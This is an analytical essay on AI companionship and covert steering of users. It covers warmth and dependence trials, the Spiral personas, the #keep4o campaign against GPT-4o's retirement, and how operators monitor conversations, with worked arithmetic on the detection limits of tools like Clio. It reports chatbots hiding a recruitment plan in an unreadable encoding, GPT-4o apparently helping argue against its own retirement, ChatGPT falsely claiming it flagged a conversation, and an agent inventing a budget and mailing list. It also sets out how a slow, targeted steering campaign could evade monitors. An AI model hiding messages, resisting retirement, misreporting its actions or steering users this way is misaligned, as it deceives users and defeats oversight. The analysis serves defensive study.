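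Most participants were barely dependent on the chatbot. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the most emotional dependence, they averaged 1.45 after the first week. People who spent more time with it each day finished the month more dependent, lonelier and less sociable than others who had started at the same level. But participants decided for themselves how long to stay, so growing loneliness may have led them to the chatbot rather than the reverse. Every group also used a chatbot, so there is no comparison with a month without one.

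The features that Fang and colleagues assigned at random had small and rather unexpected effects. At typical levels of use, people who typed became slightly more dependent on the chatbot than people who spoke, although a voice might seem more human. People given personal topics became slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything. Participants who trusted the chatbot more tended to depend on it more, but the researchers measured trust only at the end, so it is unclear which came first.

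### A month with warmer and colder models

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports a larger trial that varied the model's warmth. The trial recruited 2,028 British adults for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A third had already used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily, mostly with general assistants such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's 0.15% therefore seems to be the extreme end of a fairly common habit.

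Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector for Llama 3.1, an open model. Adding this set of numbers to the model's internal calculations makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes the model colder. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, talked about themselves and showed an interest in their relationship with the user. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions and to discuss either emotional matters or British politics.

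The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants reported | Difference with warm versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling that the model understood them | +10.3 |
| Relying on the model | +2.7 |
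| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Believing that AI is really conscious | +4.9 |

The warm versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. Participants found them less appealing over the month but grew sadder at the end of conversations, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose the model. Kirk and colleagues treat this combination of liking something less and wanting it more as an early sign of dependence, and found it in 23% of participants.

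Warmth accounted for only a small part of that 23%. The researchers estimate one extra case for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, which implies a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. For people who had both a warm model and emotional conversations, the estimate is one extra case for every 11. At that rate, the companion app in the invented power line case would produce about 900,000 extra cases among its ten million users in a month. However, feeling somewhat sadder at the end of a chat is very different from obeying the chatbot.

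To check these answers against behavior, Kirk and colleagues let participants in the month-long group spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end. About 44% did, roughly twice the rate in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, so part of this difference may come from who took part.

The moderately warm version had the strongest effects on attachment, and the warmest put people off. By the study's measure, typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that moderate level. Letting the model see earlier conversations made little difference to attachment, even though people often credit memory for their bond with an assistant. Emotional topics increased reliance by 8.6 points compared with politics. Fang and colleagues found less dependence with personal topics, but their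 comparison group could also choose to talk about feelings.

The shift in beliefs about consciousness comes closest, in either trial, to showing persuasion over repeated sessions. People who had talked to a warm version only once showed no such shift a month later. Repetition may have mattered, or the effect of a single conversation may have faded by then. The warm models' replies also included claims of having feelings, so participants were in effect given a case for AI consciousness. Neither trial tested whether attachment to a model makes people easier to persuade about something else, such as a power line.

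### The Spiral accounts

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (September 2025), Adele Lopez traces how users attached to their chatbots came to post about the Spiral. Most had been talking to GPT-4o. In April they reported that their chatbot had "awakened", and by May many were introducing its persona on Reddit. They stopped posting about their earlier interests. By the summer, some were posting almost nothing but text the chatbot had written, and one user joked about people becoming "copy and paste bots".

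Many then began what Lopez calls a project. They published manifestos, founded forums and websites, campaigned for AI rights, or circulated short prompts meant to produce similar personas. Lopez tried a few of the prompts and found that about half worked, even on GPT-5. Lopez later estimated in a piece for CivAI that about 30% of cases led to a project.

That rate is high for something that can take up a person's evenings for months. But it covers only people who had already gone public, and Lopez searched by hand and chose which accounts to include.

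Lopez suspects that a March 27 update to GPT-4o caused these cases, because they multiplied at the start of April. Many people blamed the sycophantic April update, but it came more than three weeks later. If Lopez is right, OpenAI's rollback of that update presumably returned everyone to the version that had caused the cases. About half of the accounts Lopez followed stopped posting about the Spiral after OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August. The model soon came back for subscribers, though, so the decline may have had other causes, such as boredom.

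The blogger nostalgebraist objected to Lopez's comparison with parasites, saying that these people may have believed that a conscious being was in distress and needed their help. Anyone who believed that might well post strange manifestos, just as Christians spread the Bible because they think it is true. On this view, they were misguided altruists, and the important question was why they believed it. Lopez agreed that many acted from altruism and curiosity, but thought the chatbots had also given them an inflated sense of their own importance. Another commenter thought that people drawn into such states often had that sense already.

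*Persona Parasitology*, a longer reply, applies the comparison to the idea that spreads instead of to the persona. On this view, an idea could spread aggressively through chatbots that were all sincerely friendly. The essay predicts that ideas spread through public posts will be more harmful than those that depend on a long private relationship, because a private relationship ends if the person breaks down. That would be mildly reassuring, because the cases nobody hears about would be the gentler ones. The essay also predicts that distinct strains will have appeared by late 2026, which someone could now check, and acknowledges that continued uniformity would be evidence against strong selection.

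Users copying one another may not fully explain why the personas are similar. One commenter produced examples of older models writing about recursion and their own awareness in similar terms, the earliest from 2023. Lopez also reports getting GPT-4o to produce Spiral ideas without a special prompt.

In one exchange, the chatbots produced something like a recruitment plan. As users pasted messages between their chatbots, the text switched to a standard computer encoding that people cannot read at sight. Lopez decoded it and found rules against killing, roles for new recruits, and a schedule of three posts a day on X and one comment a day on Reddit. Employees of the Internet Research Agency also had quotas, but they were paid and managed. Lopez does not report that anyone followed the chatbots' schedule.

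### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Protests began within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 6 to 14.

Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One person had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another complained that losing the model was a huge blow to a creative business. Most posts expressed neither, and only about a quarter could be described as mourning the model.

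Lai then asked why private grief became a public campaign. Among posts that described the change as "forced" or "imposed" on users, 51.6% (16 of 31) used the language of rights, such as choice or consent, compared with about 15% of other posts. Lai calls the result suggestive. People who talk about force may also tend to talk about rights, whatever happens to their software.

Lai's other explanation is that many of these users thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o and OpenAI's service. Customers who dislike a change can usually leave or complain, but these users could not take their companion elsewhere, so they could only complain. Lopez, by contrast, often saw users move a persona to another company's model. Perhaps fewer people had thought of this in the first week, the period Lai covers.

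The 1,482 posts Lai studied came from just 381 accounts, an average of almost four each. These users were writing for an audience and may have exaggerated their feelings. But having an audience also made coordination easier, because a public hashtag creates common knowledge that separate private chats lack.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. OpenAI (2026) said that some paying users had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A petition to keep the model drew more than 20,000 signatures.

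OpenAI did not say how many people made up the 0.1%. If it was 0.1% of 800 million weekly users, the petition had one name for every 40 people still choosing the model. The proportion could be higher if OpenAI meant 0.1% of daily users, since there are fewer of them. Some signers may also have been former users or sympathizers.

### The users' own case

Much of what the campaigners wanted is what any customers might want when a company withdraws a product they pay for. In the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026), the organizers complain that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised plenty of notice before any future model retirement, but that they got 15 days. They say thousands of people renewed their subscriptions because of such assurances. They demanded the model's return, the release of its weights and an apology. They also called on American regulators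 to investigate, and threatened to cancel their subscriptions together on February 13.

They also dispute the 0.1% figure. Most ChatGPT users had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o, so counting them makes the model look less popular than it was among people who could. This is a fair objection, since a usage figure can be accurate and still be low because of a paywall.

The organizers think the protest goes beyond ordinary consumer dissatisfaction. They say GPT-4o helped disabled and neurodivergent people manage daily life, and they consider it insulting to call this reliance addiction or delusion. The movement surveyed 604 people, and 75% said the model had increased their contact with other humans. The survey probably attracted the model's keenest supporters, so it is weak evidence about typical users. The organizers also overstate Lai's findings by presenting them as proof that the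 protest was mathematically predictable.

Still, the consumer explanation accounts for most of the campaign's demands. It is also consistent with the evidence of attachment, since someone can love a chatbot and have a legitimate complaint about a broken promise.

### No planner, no hidden aim and little sacrifice

Users protested in August when OpenAI removed the model, and nobody appears to have planned the protest. By February the campaign had organizers, but they made their demands, their deadline and an email address public.

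A hidden aim is harder to rule out because GPT-4o helped write its own defense. CivAI recounts that an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said the model had clearly written many of the messages he received asking for its return. Lopez has wondered whether it was really luck that the model won such devoted defenders. A simpler explanation is that people who used GPT-4o to write everything else also used it to write their complaints. To tell these apart, researchers would need to see whether the model suggested campaigning in the conversations before the user did. They could also ask it to write a letter supporting its own retirement, which a merely agreeable model would presumably do.

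The organizers accuse OpenAI of changing GPT-4o's instructions after the January announcement so that the model would present the move to a newer one as positive, safe and beneficial. If so, the company was using people's trust in the assistant to get them to accept a business decision. This would be a mild example, and a clumsy one since users found out, but a less scrupulous operator could use the same method to calm its customers about something worse.

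Attached users may also be unusually good at noticing such changes. In September 2025, according to the press release, they spotted within days that ChatGPT was sending some of their conversations to a different model. OpenAI has confirmed that it reroutes sensitive conversations to safer models. A controller who had spent months making users love an assistant would therefore have to alter it carefully. But these users noticed a change of tone, and an assistant could adopt a hidden aim without changing its tone.

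The campaign was ordinary activism, and it also required little of people. Signing a petition or posting on X takes minutes, and cancelling a subscription saves money, though it means giving up the service. The organizers describe people mailing handwritten letters and filming themselves in tears, which takes more effort but carries no legal risk. The Spiral projects took far more time, but no one seems to have risked arrest for them.

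Almost all this effort was on behalf of AI. The #keep4o campaigners wanted their model back, and the Spiral users promoted their personas, their doctrine and AI rights. Attached users can easily adopt such a cause because they are afraid of losing the assistant. These cases don't show that the same people would have protested against a power line because GPT-4o asked them to. An operator could more plausibly use their fear directly, by having the assistant warn them that a new law would take it away. They might then lobby hard for the operator's interests, and many would sincerely deny that anyone had prompted them to.

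### A park in San Francisco

AI agents, models that can carry out tasks on a computer, have openly invited people to gather in person at least twice. For its AI Village experiment, AI Digest gave four agents a computer each, internet access and a shared group chat. Its *Season 2 Recap* describes how they chose to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people.

The agents organized the event poorly. One invented a budget, and later a mailing list of 93 people, which the others spent four days trying to find. By the twentieth day, AI Digest's staff had told them to stop looking for a venue and pick a park. The agents also needed a human to run the event, so one of them advertised for a volunteer on Twitter. Larissa Schiavo offered, partly out of curiosity. According to *Primary Hope*, Claude emailed her the place and time 15 minutes later. On June 18, 2025, 23 people gathered in Dolores Park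 to hear the story and vote on how it should continue.

Newer agents tried again in June 2026, with Schiavo's help from the start and a paid venue. More than 70 people said they would come, and 15 did, according to an AI-written summary in AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026). These agents produced schedules, signs and backup plans within days, so a lack of organizing ability probably didn't keep people away. Marking yourself as going took as little effort as it had on the Internet Research Agency's event pages.

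The people who came to both events could know that AI agents had invited them, and that was probably what attracted many of them. A covert organizer would have to give people another reason to attend.

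## What monitoring can find, from a week of Claude conversations to a worked calculation

The agents that invited people to Dolores Park did so openly, but someone organizing people covertly through an assistant would leave most of the evidence in private conversations on the operator's servers. Anthropic and OpenAI already have software that searches millions of such conversations, and both have published accounts of what it found. An honest operator could probably use similar software to catch a large campaign, but an operator running the campaign itself would not want to.

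### How Clio groups conversations

Anthropic's system, Clio, shows its staff what people use Claude for without showing them the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted Claude to do. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for answers that mean similar things, and uses these to sort the conversations into groups.
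3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. The software discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. Another model then reads the remaining summaries and removes any that still contain private information.
5. The software arranges the groups into broader categories, so that an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to something like help with a dark comedy.

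Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

Anthropic also uses Clio to catch people who abuse Claude. For this, it keeps the small groups, and a few authorized employees can trace a group back to the accounts in it. In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations from many accounts, all asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Simpler tools that look for matching text would have missed several of the schemes Clio found.

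A million conversations about a power line that all mentioned the first Monday in May would leave a similar pattern, but Clio would find it only if an analyst asked the right question. If the analyst asked what the user wanted, Clio might group these conversations under stress at work or trouble sleeping. It would probably create a separate group for that date if the analyst asked what the assistant had encouraged the user to do.

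Anthropic has also used Clio to look for problems nobody had predicted. In the months before the 2024 US elections, it had Claude pick out political conversations, used Clio to group them, and had staff review the groups. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work, which its rules forbid.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that something is absent. It finds patterns across many conversations, so it is little help in finding a single extreme case. It also can't show what people do after they close the app.

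### The disempowerment study

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to study how Claude might be harming its users' judgment, analyzing 1.5 million conversations from the week of December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest for three kinds of distortion, from none to severe. The rates below are from Anthropic's summary of the study.

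| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These are rates of potential harm, since a conversation rarely shows what the user really values or does next. About one conversation in 2,100 showed signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. Some of these users seem to have ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief at the end of the conversation.

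Sharma and colleagues also looked for circumstances that might make users easier to influence. About one conversation in 1,200 showed severe attachment to Claude, and one in 2,500 showed severe dependence on it. Distortion was more common in these conversations. This could be because dependence makes people easier to steer, or because personal troubles lead some people both to depend on Claude and to seek its approval for strange beliefs.

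Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the people giving ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

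Users gave the flagged conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were lower when users seemed to regret something they had done on Claude's advice, but still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. An operator that waited for complaints would therefore hear little from users its assistant had convinced of something false.

None of this suggests that Claude was pursuing a hidden goal. Users mostly asked for the judgments and scripts they got, and Claude agreed too readily. A covert campaign would push many people in the same direction, but one user believed in a government plot and another in a divine calling. The ratings measured how serious each distortion was, so analysts looking for a campaign would also have to check whether the distortions pointed the same way.

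The rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but this measure counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as agreement. A few such mistakes could greatly change a rate of one in 1,300.

### Half a year, one conversation at a time

The study's most important limitation for this threat is that it rated each conversation separately, without the user's history. Privacy restrictions prevented Sharma and colleagues from following anyone across conversations.

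In the invented power line case, one user talks with the companion app for half a year. In November the assistant sympathizes about the user's headaches. In January it mentions that some people who live near power lines have them too. In March it asks why officials have not answered a question about this, and in late April it says that decent people are planning to do something on Monday. A reader with all four conversations might see the pattern. A model that saw only one of them would classify the assistant as sympathetic or, at worst, biased. On the study's scale, biased information counts as a moderate potential for reality distortion, and about one conversation in 245 already had that rating.

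Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mostly work on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It suggests studying users as well as messages. Operators can already do some of this. For example, OpenAI has an automated system that tracks each account's history of policy violations. But a record of what the assistant had told each user would be far more intimate than a record of that user's violations.

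### What OpenAI looks for

OpenAI has tried starting from users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how models searched for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then checked whether ChatGPT had done something to cause it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. Users did not seem to have noticed some of the faults. In one conversation, ChatGPT had ended eight replies in a row with the same unnecessary question, which would have been harmless if asked only once.

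The method could completely miss successful radicalization because it starts with unhappy users. Someone who has just become convinced that officials are causing his headaches may feel better than he has in months. The thumbs-up ratings for Claude suggest that many misled users feel this way.

OpenAI is also hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real conversations, according to leaked documents reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, though it acknowledges that some gets through. Their work is meant to improve ChatGPT's replies, partly by making it flatter people less. A contractor who noticed a strange remark about a power line would probably mark the reply down, but would have no reason to suspect that other users were reading the same thing.

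A much smaller group deals with dangerous conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes it as tiny and unable to keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. OpenAI reported more than 200 cases to the police in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), but did not say what the cases involved. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account reached human reviewers in 2025, but they did not report it.

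These teams' findings depend on what their employers have told them to look for. The New York Times reported that when ChatGPT became much more flattering in 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, and the company did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. An assistant that steers its own users would not fit those categories either.

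Even a large team can read only a small share of what people write. If 500 contractors each read 200 conversations a day, they would read 100,000 in total, or one in 1,000 on a service with 100 million conversations a day.

### Searching for 1,000 users among 100 million

Software can scan every conversation, but it makes mistakes. Suppose a hidden goal leads an assistant to push only 1,000 of its 100 million users towards violence. The operator's detector flags 99% of the targeted users and wrongly flags only 1% of the others.

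The detector finds 990 of the 1,000 targets. It also flags 1% of the other 99,999,000 users, which is 999,990 people. The operator has about a million names, and only roughly one in 1,000 is a target. If each name took ten minutes to review, 90 people would need about a year to check them all.

A second detector would help if it made different mistakes. If it was as accurate as the first, 980 targets and about 10,000 other people would be flagged by both, so one name in 11 would be a target. But the detectors would probably be wrong about many of the same people, such as novelists writing about terrorists. A single detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary user in 100,000 for half of the people it flagged to be targets. The detectors in published studies, including the one that looked for manipulative tactics in Google DeepMind's experiments, are far worse than this.

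The operator could not protect each target this way, but it might still discover the scheme. A reviewer who checked the million names in random order would reach the first real target after about 1,000 names, roughly a month's work for one person. If the assistant had openly encouraged murder, that target's conversation would be enough to start an investigation. The reviewer would probably mark the conversation as another false alarm if the assistant had only made selective remarks about officials.

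The arithmetic is very different when an assistant steers everyone. The owner of the companion app changed the instructions for all ten million users. Suppose a poor detector flags 2% of steered users and 1% of ordinary ones. It would be useless for telling whether the assistant had steered a particular person, but the total number of flags would double.

### Looking for a change in the average

Analysts can therefore ask whether the assistant's replies as a whole have changed, without deciding which users it has steered. Suppose 1.0% of its conversations normally contain a reply slanted towards some cause, and an update raises this to 1.1%. To detect the rise, analysts need this many conversations from before the update and the same number from after it:

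n = 7.85 × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

Here p0 is the old rate and p1 the new one, written as fractions. The number 7.85 applies when the analysts accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it is real (80% power).

With p0 = 0.010 and p1 = 0.011, the part in square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.010879, or 0.020779. Multiplying by 7.85 gives about 0.163. Dividing that by the square of the difference between the rates, 0.001² or 0.000001, gives about 163,000 conversations per group. At the price Tamkin and colleagues give, running Clio on both groups would cost about $160, though judging slant carefully might cost more than summarizing.

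Suppose the assistant pushes only 1% of its users, and the share of their conversations that are slanted rises from 1.0% to 1.1%. The share for all users then rises from 1.000% to 1.001%. The difference is 100 times smaller, and the formula squares it, so the analysts need about 1.55 billion conversations per group. A service with 100 million conversations a day would take a month to produce enough for both groups.

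| What the analysts are trying to detect | Conversations needed per group |
|---|---|
| A rise from 1.0% to 2.0% among all users | 2,300 |
| A rise from 1.0% to 1.1% among all users | 163,000 |
| A rise from 1.0% to 10% among 1% of users, using the overall average | 200,000 |
| A rise from 1.0% to 1.1% among 1% of users, using the overall average | 1.55 billion |
| The same rise, using only the conversations of those users | 163,000 |
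| The same rise, if those users are one of 1,000 subgroups tested | 500,000 |

The last two rows show why analysts should compare subgroups, such as young men, people in one region or people who have just lost a job. If they knew which users the assistant was pushing, they would again need only 163,000 conversations per version. But they won't know, so they have to test many subgroups, and some will look suspicious by chance. With 1,000 tests at 5% significance, about 50 would be false alarms.

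The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, this raises the number of conversations needed from the affected subgroup to about 500,000 for each version. If every user of the companion app had one conversation a day, a subgroup of 1% of its users would produce that many in five days.

The correction doesn't help if the analysts never test the right subgroup. An assistant with memory might pick out recently divorced people who distrust officials and live near the planned line. Analysts who divided users by age and region would scatter these people across dozens of groups. They could let software suggest subgroups, but the software would have to sort users by loneliness, politics and health, and the resulting list would be useful to a manipulator.

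The formula can also underestimate how many conversations are needed. It treats every conversation as independent, although one user may account for hundreds of them, and it assumes that analysts can recognize a slanted reply without error. If their judge model caught 80% of slanted conversations and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, they would need about 1.5 million conversations per group instead of 163,000. A large operator could still manage that, as long as the judge had the same error rates on both versions. But with 5% of ordinary conversations wrongly flagged, anyone trying to identify individual targets would have too many false alarms to check.

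A campaign would probably have to be much larger than the smallest one analysts could detect. A rise of a tenth of a percentage point is one extra slanted conversation in every 1,000. If the companion app's ten million users each had one conversation a day, that would be about 1.8 million extra slanted conversations over six months, or fewer than one for every five users. In the persuasion experiments, most of the effect of a single conversation disappeared within months. The owner wanted to convince a million people and keep them convinced, so he would need far more slanted conversations, and each increase would make the change easier to detect. A scheme that needs only ten people would be harder to detect.

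### Finding something to compare with

A real change in the average might still have nothing to do with the assistant. If a newspaper reported a cancer cluster near the power line, conversations about it would increase everywhere. The analysts therefore need to know how a clean assistant would have behaved with the same users in the same week.

The most convenient comparison is with an earlier version of the model. Working only from conversations, OpenAI's judges picked up already known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, including GPT-5's cooler tone. But the users and the news may have changed since the earlier version, which is partly why Sharma and colleagues could not explain the rise they found. An operator can avoid this problem by randomly assigning users to the old or new version, much as Facebook randomized who saw its voting message. If somebody had already compromised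 the old version, though, the comparison would show no difference.

The analysts could also give a trusted model the same prompts. OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that users voluntarily shared, and had five of its recent models each write a new final reply to each one. It then graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehavior and safety problems. Because every model answered the same conversations, differences between their replies could not come from news events or a change in users.

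OpenAI wanted to know whether old public conversations could reveal problems in current private ones. It noted that people who share their chats may avoid sensitive subjects, and that people now use AI differently. Slow steering adds another difficulty. If earlier messages have already persuaded the user that officials are lying, a trusted model that writes only the last reply may go along with that belief. Analysts would have to replay the conversation from the beginning, with a simulated user who could respond differently.

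It may also be hard to find a model that everyone trusts. In the Convovo test, GPT and Grok recommended different parties' candidates, and neither could serve as a neutral standard for the other. Such a difference shows that at least one model is slanted, but people would still have to argue about which.

Scripted test accounts give the analysts the most control, because they can send identical messages to an assistant every week and watch for a change. Outsiders can do this too, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected only 180 replies from each chatbot. By the formula, a sample that size can reliably reveal a rise from 1% only if the new rate is roughly 7% or higher. If an assistant targets lonely people, a test account would also need months of believable conversation before the assistant targeted it.

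### When the operator is the culprit

An operator can do all of this with its own logs, but the owner of the companion app has no reason to. He might still run something like Clio to see how many users had begun to worry about the power line. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues developed to find attached and vulnerable people could help him choose whom to approach. Tamkin and colleagues recognize that tools like theirs could threaten privacy and civil liberties, and say that Anthropic limits who can use Clio and does not let it analyze conversations by location. Another operator could leave out both protections.

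If the owner rents his model, its developer might notice. Anthropic runs Clio on some traffic from businesses that use Claude through its developer service, but excludes certain customers, including trusted organizations whose conversations it has agreed not to keep. If the owner runs an open model on his own machines, nobody else has the logs. People outside the company would then have to test the app, persuade users to share their conversations, or hear from an employee.

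### Testing from outside

Outside groups already test live assistants and find faults. In October 2026, Common Sense Media, a child safety group, called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). In an earlier test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, researchers posed as teenagers and rated more than half of ChatGPT's 1,200 replies as dangerous. They got it to write three suicide notes for an invented 13-year-old girl (Value the Markets, *New study sheds light on ChatGPT's alarming interactions with teens*).

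Outsiders can also check whether an operator keeps its promises. The main finding of *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) was that a protection meant to warn parents had not done so. A missing alert is clearly a failure, but a promise not to promote any cause would be harder to check because a single slanted reply might be an accident.

People can see without a comparison group that a suicide note for a child is wrong, or that a promised alert never arrived. But a remark about power lines is suspicious only if the assistant makes it too often or to certain people, so testers would need thousands of conversations from different kinds of accounts. A test that large might attract the owner's attention, and he could then give the accounts he suspects of testing a clean version of the assistant.

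### Transcripts from users

Real users have months of history with the assistant, which test accounts lack. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, used one such history to study how ChatGPT had drawn a user named Allan Brooks into a delusion over about three weeks. Fortune (2025) reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness and broke free of the delusion with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. Adler read all of Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, about a million words, so he could follow the whole course of the delusion, which Clio's separate summaries would have broken up.

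Adler also found that users can't rely on an assistant to report itself. ChatGPT told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation for review at OpenAI. It couldn't do this, as Futurism explains, but it was so insistent that Adler briefly wondered whether OpenAI had added the feature since he left. A user of the companion app who asked whether anybody was checking the assistant might also get a false assurance.

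One user's chat history can't show that an assistant is treating thousands of people the same way. Researchers need a large collection of conversations to show that, and the existing collections are unrepresentative. The Washington Post analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations from June 2024 to August 2025 that users had shared through public links and the Internet Archive had preserved, according to Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data*. If an assistant was trying to radicalize 1% of its users and they shared conversations as often as everyone else, a collection of that size would contain about 470 of their conversations. Users devoted to the assistant might share fewer, especially if it had taught them to distrust journalists.

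Researchers could learn more from a small collection by also giving each donated prompt to a trusted model. If the companion app kept bringing up the power line and the trusted model never did, a few hundred conversations might be enough to detect such a large difference. The researchers could do this without the owner's logs, system prompt or permission. The main obstacle is probably finding users willing to hand over their evening conversations. Those conversations also contain the secrets of husbands, children and colleagues who have not agreed to share them.

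### People on the inside

Somebody has to write the secret instruction, and other employees may see it. People who work with private conversations do talk to reporters. Cox's sources on Project Lily included leaked documents and a person who handles the prompts. OpenAI's hundreds of contractors reduce its users' privacy, but they are also potential witnesses. A company that wanted to steer its users would do better to have as few people as possible reading conversations, and it could present this as a privacy measure.

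A witness may not recognize what they have seen. A contractor who reads strangers' unrelated conversations could see two remarks about power lines in a month and not suspect anything. An engineer with access to the system prompt has much better evidence, because a single line might reveal the aim, and the engineer could copy it without exposing any user's conversations.

The same technology can also help a company find out who leaked information. OpenAI reportedly gives news stories about its internal affairs to a special version of ChatGPT, which searches staff emails, Slack messages and internal documents to suggest who had access to the leaked information. It is unclear whether this has caught anyone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*.

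### Inspecting the logs without reading them

A regulator with a legal right to inspect the logs would have far better evidence than any outsider, but it would also have access to millions of people's private conversations. When The New York Times demanded tens of millions of ChatGPT conversations as evidence in a lawsuit, OpenAI objected that they were highly personal and came from people with no connection to the case. It said the newspaper had earlier asked for 1.4 billion. OpenAI had its own interest in refusing, but the privacy objection is serious, and it would be stronger if a government were asking. A government that wanted to steer an assistant's users would find the logs as useful as the companion app's owner does.

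Most of the calculations above need only totals. An auditor could run its own software on the operator's servers and take away only the number of slanted conversations in each subgroup. The auditor would have to keep the subgroups large, because totals and summaries can also reveal private information about individuals. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract such information from the kind of summaries that Clio produces.

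A dishonest operator could give the auditor's software false logs. To check for this, the auditor could ask a few hundred volunteers to use the assistant normally and save copies of their conversations, then compare those copies with the logs on the operator's servers. The operator would not know who the volunteers were, so if it had rewritten one in 20 conversations, it would almost certainly have changed some of theirs.
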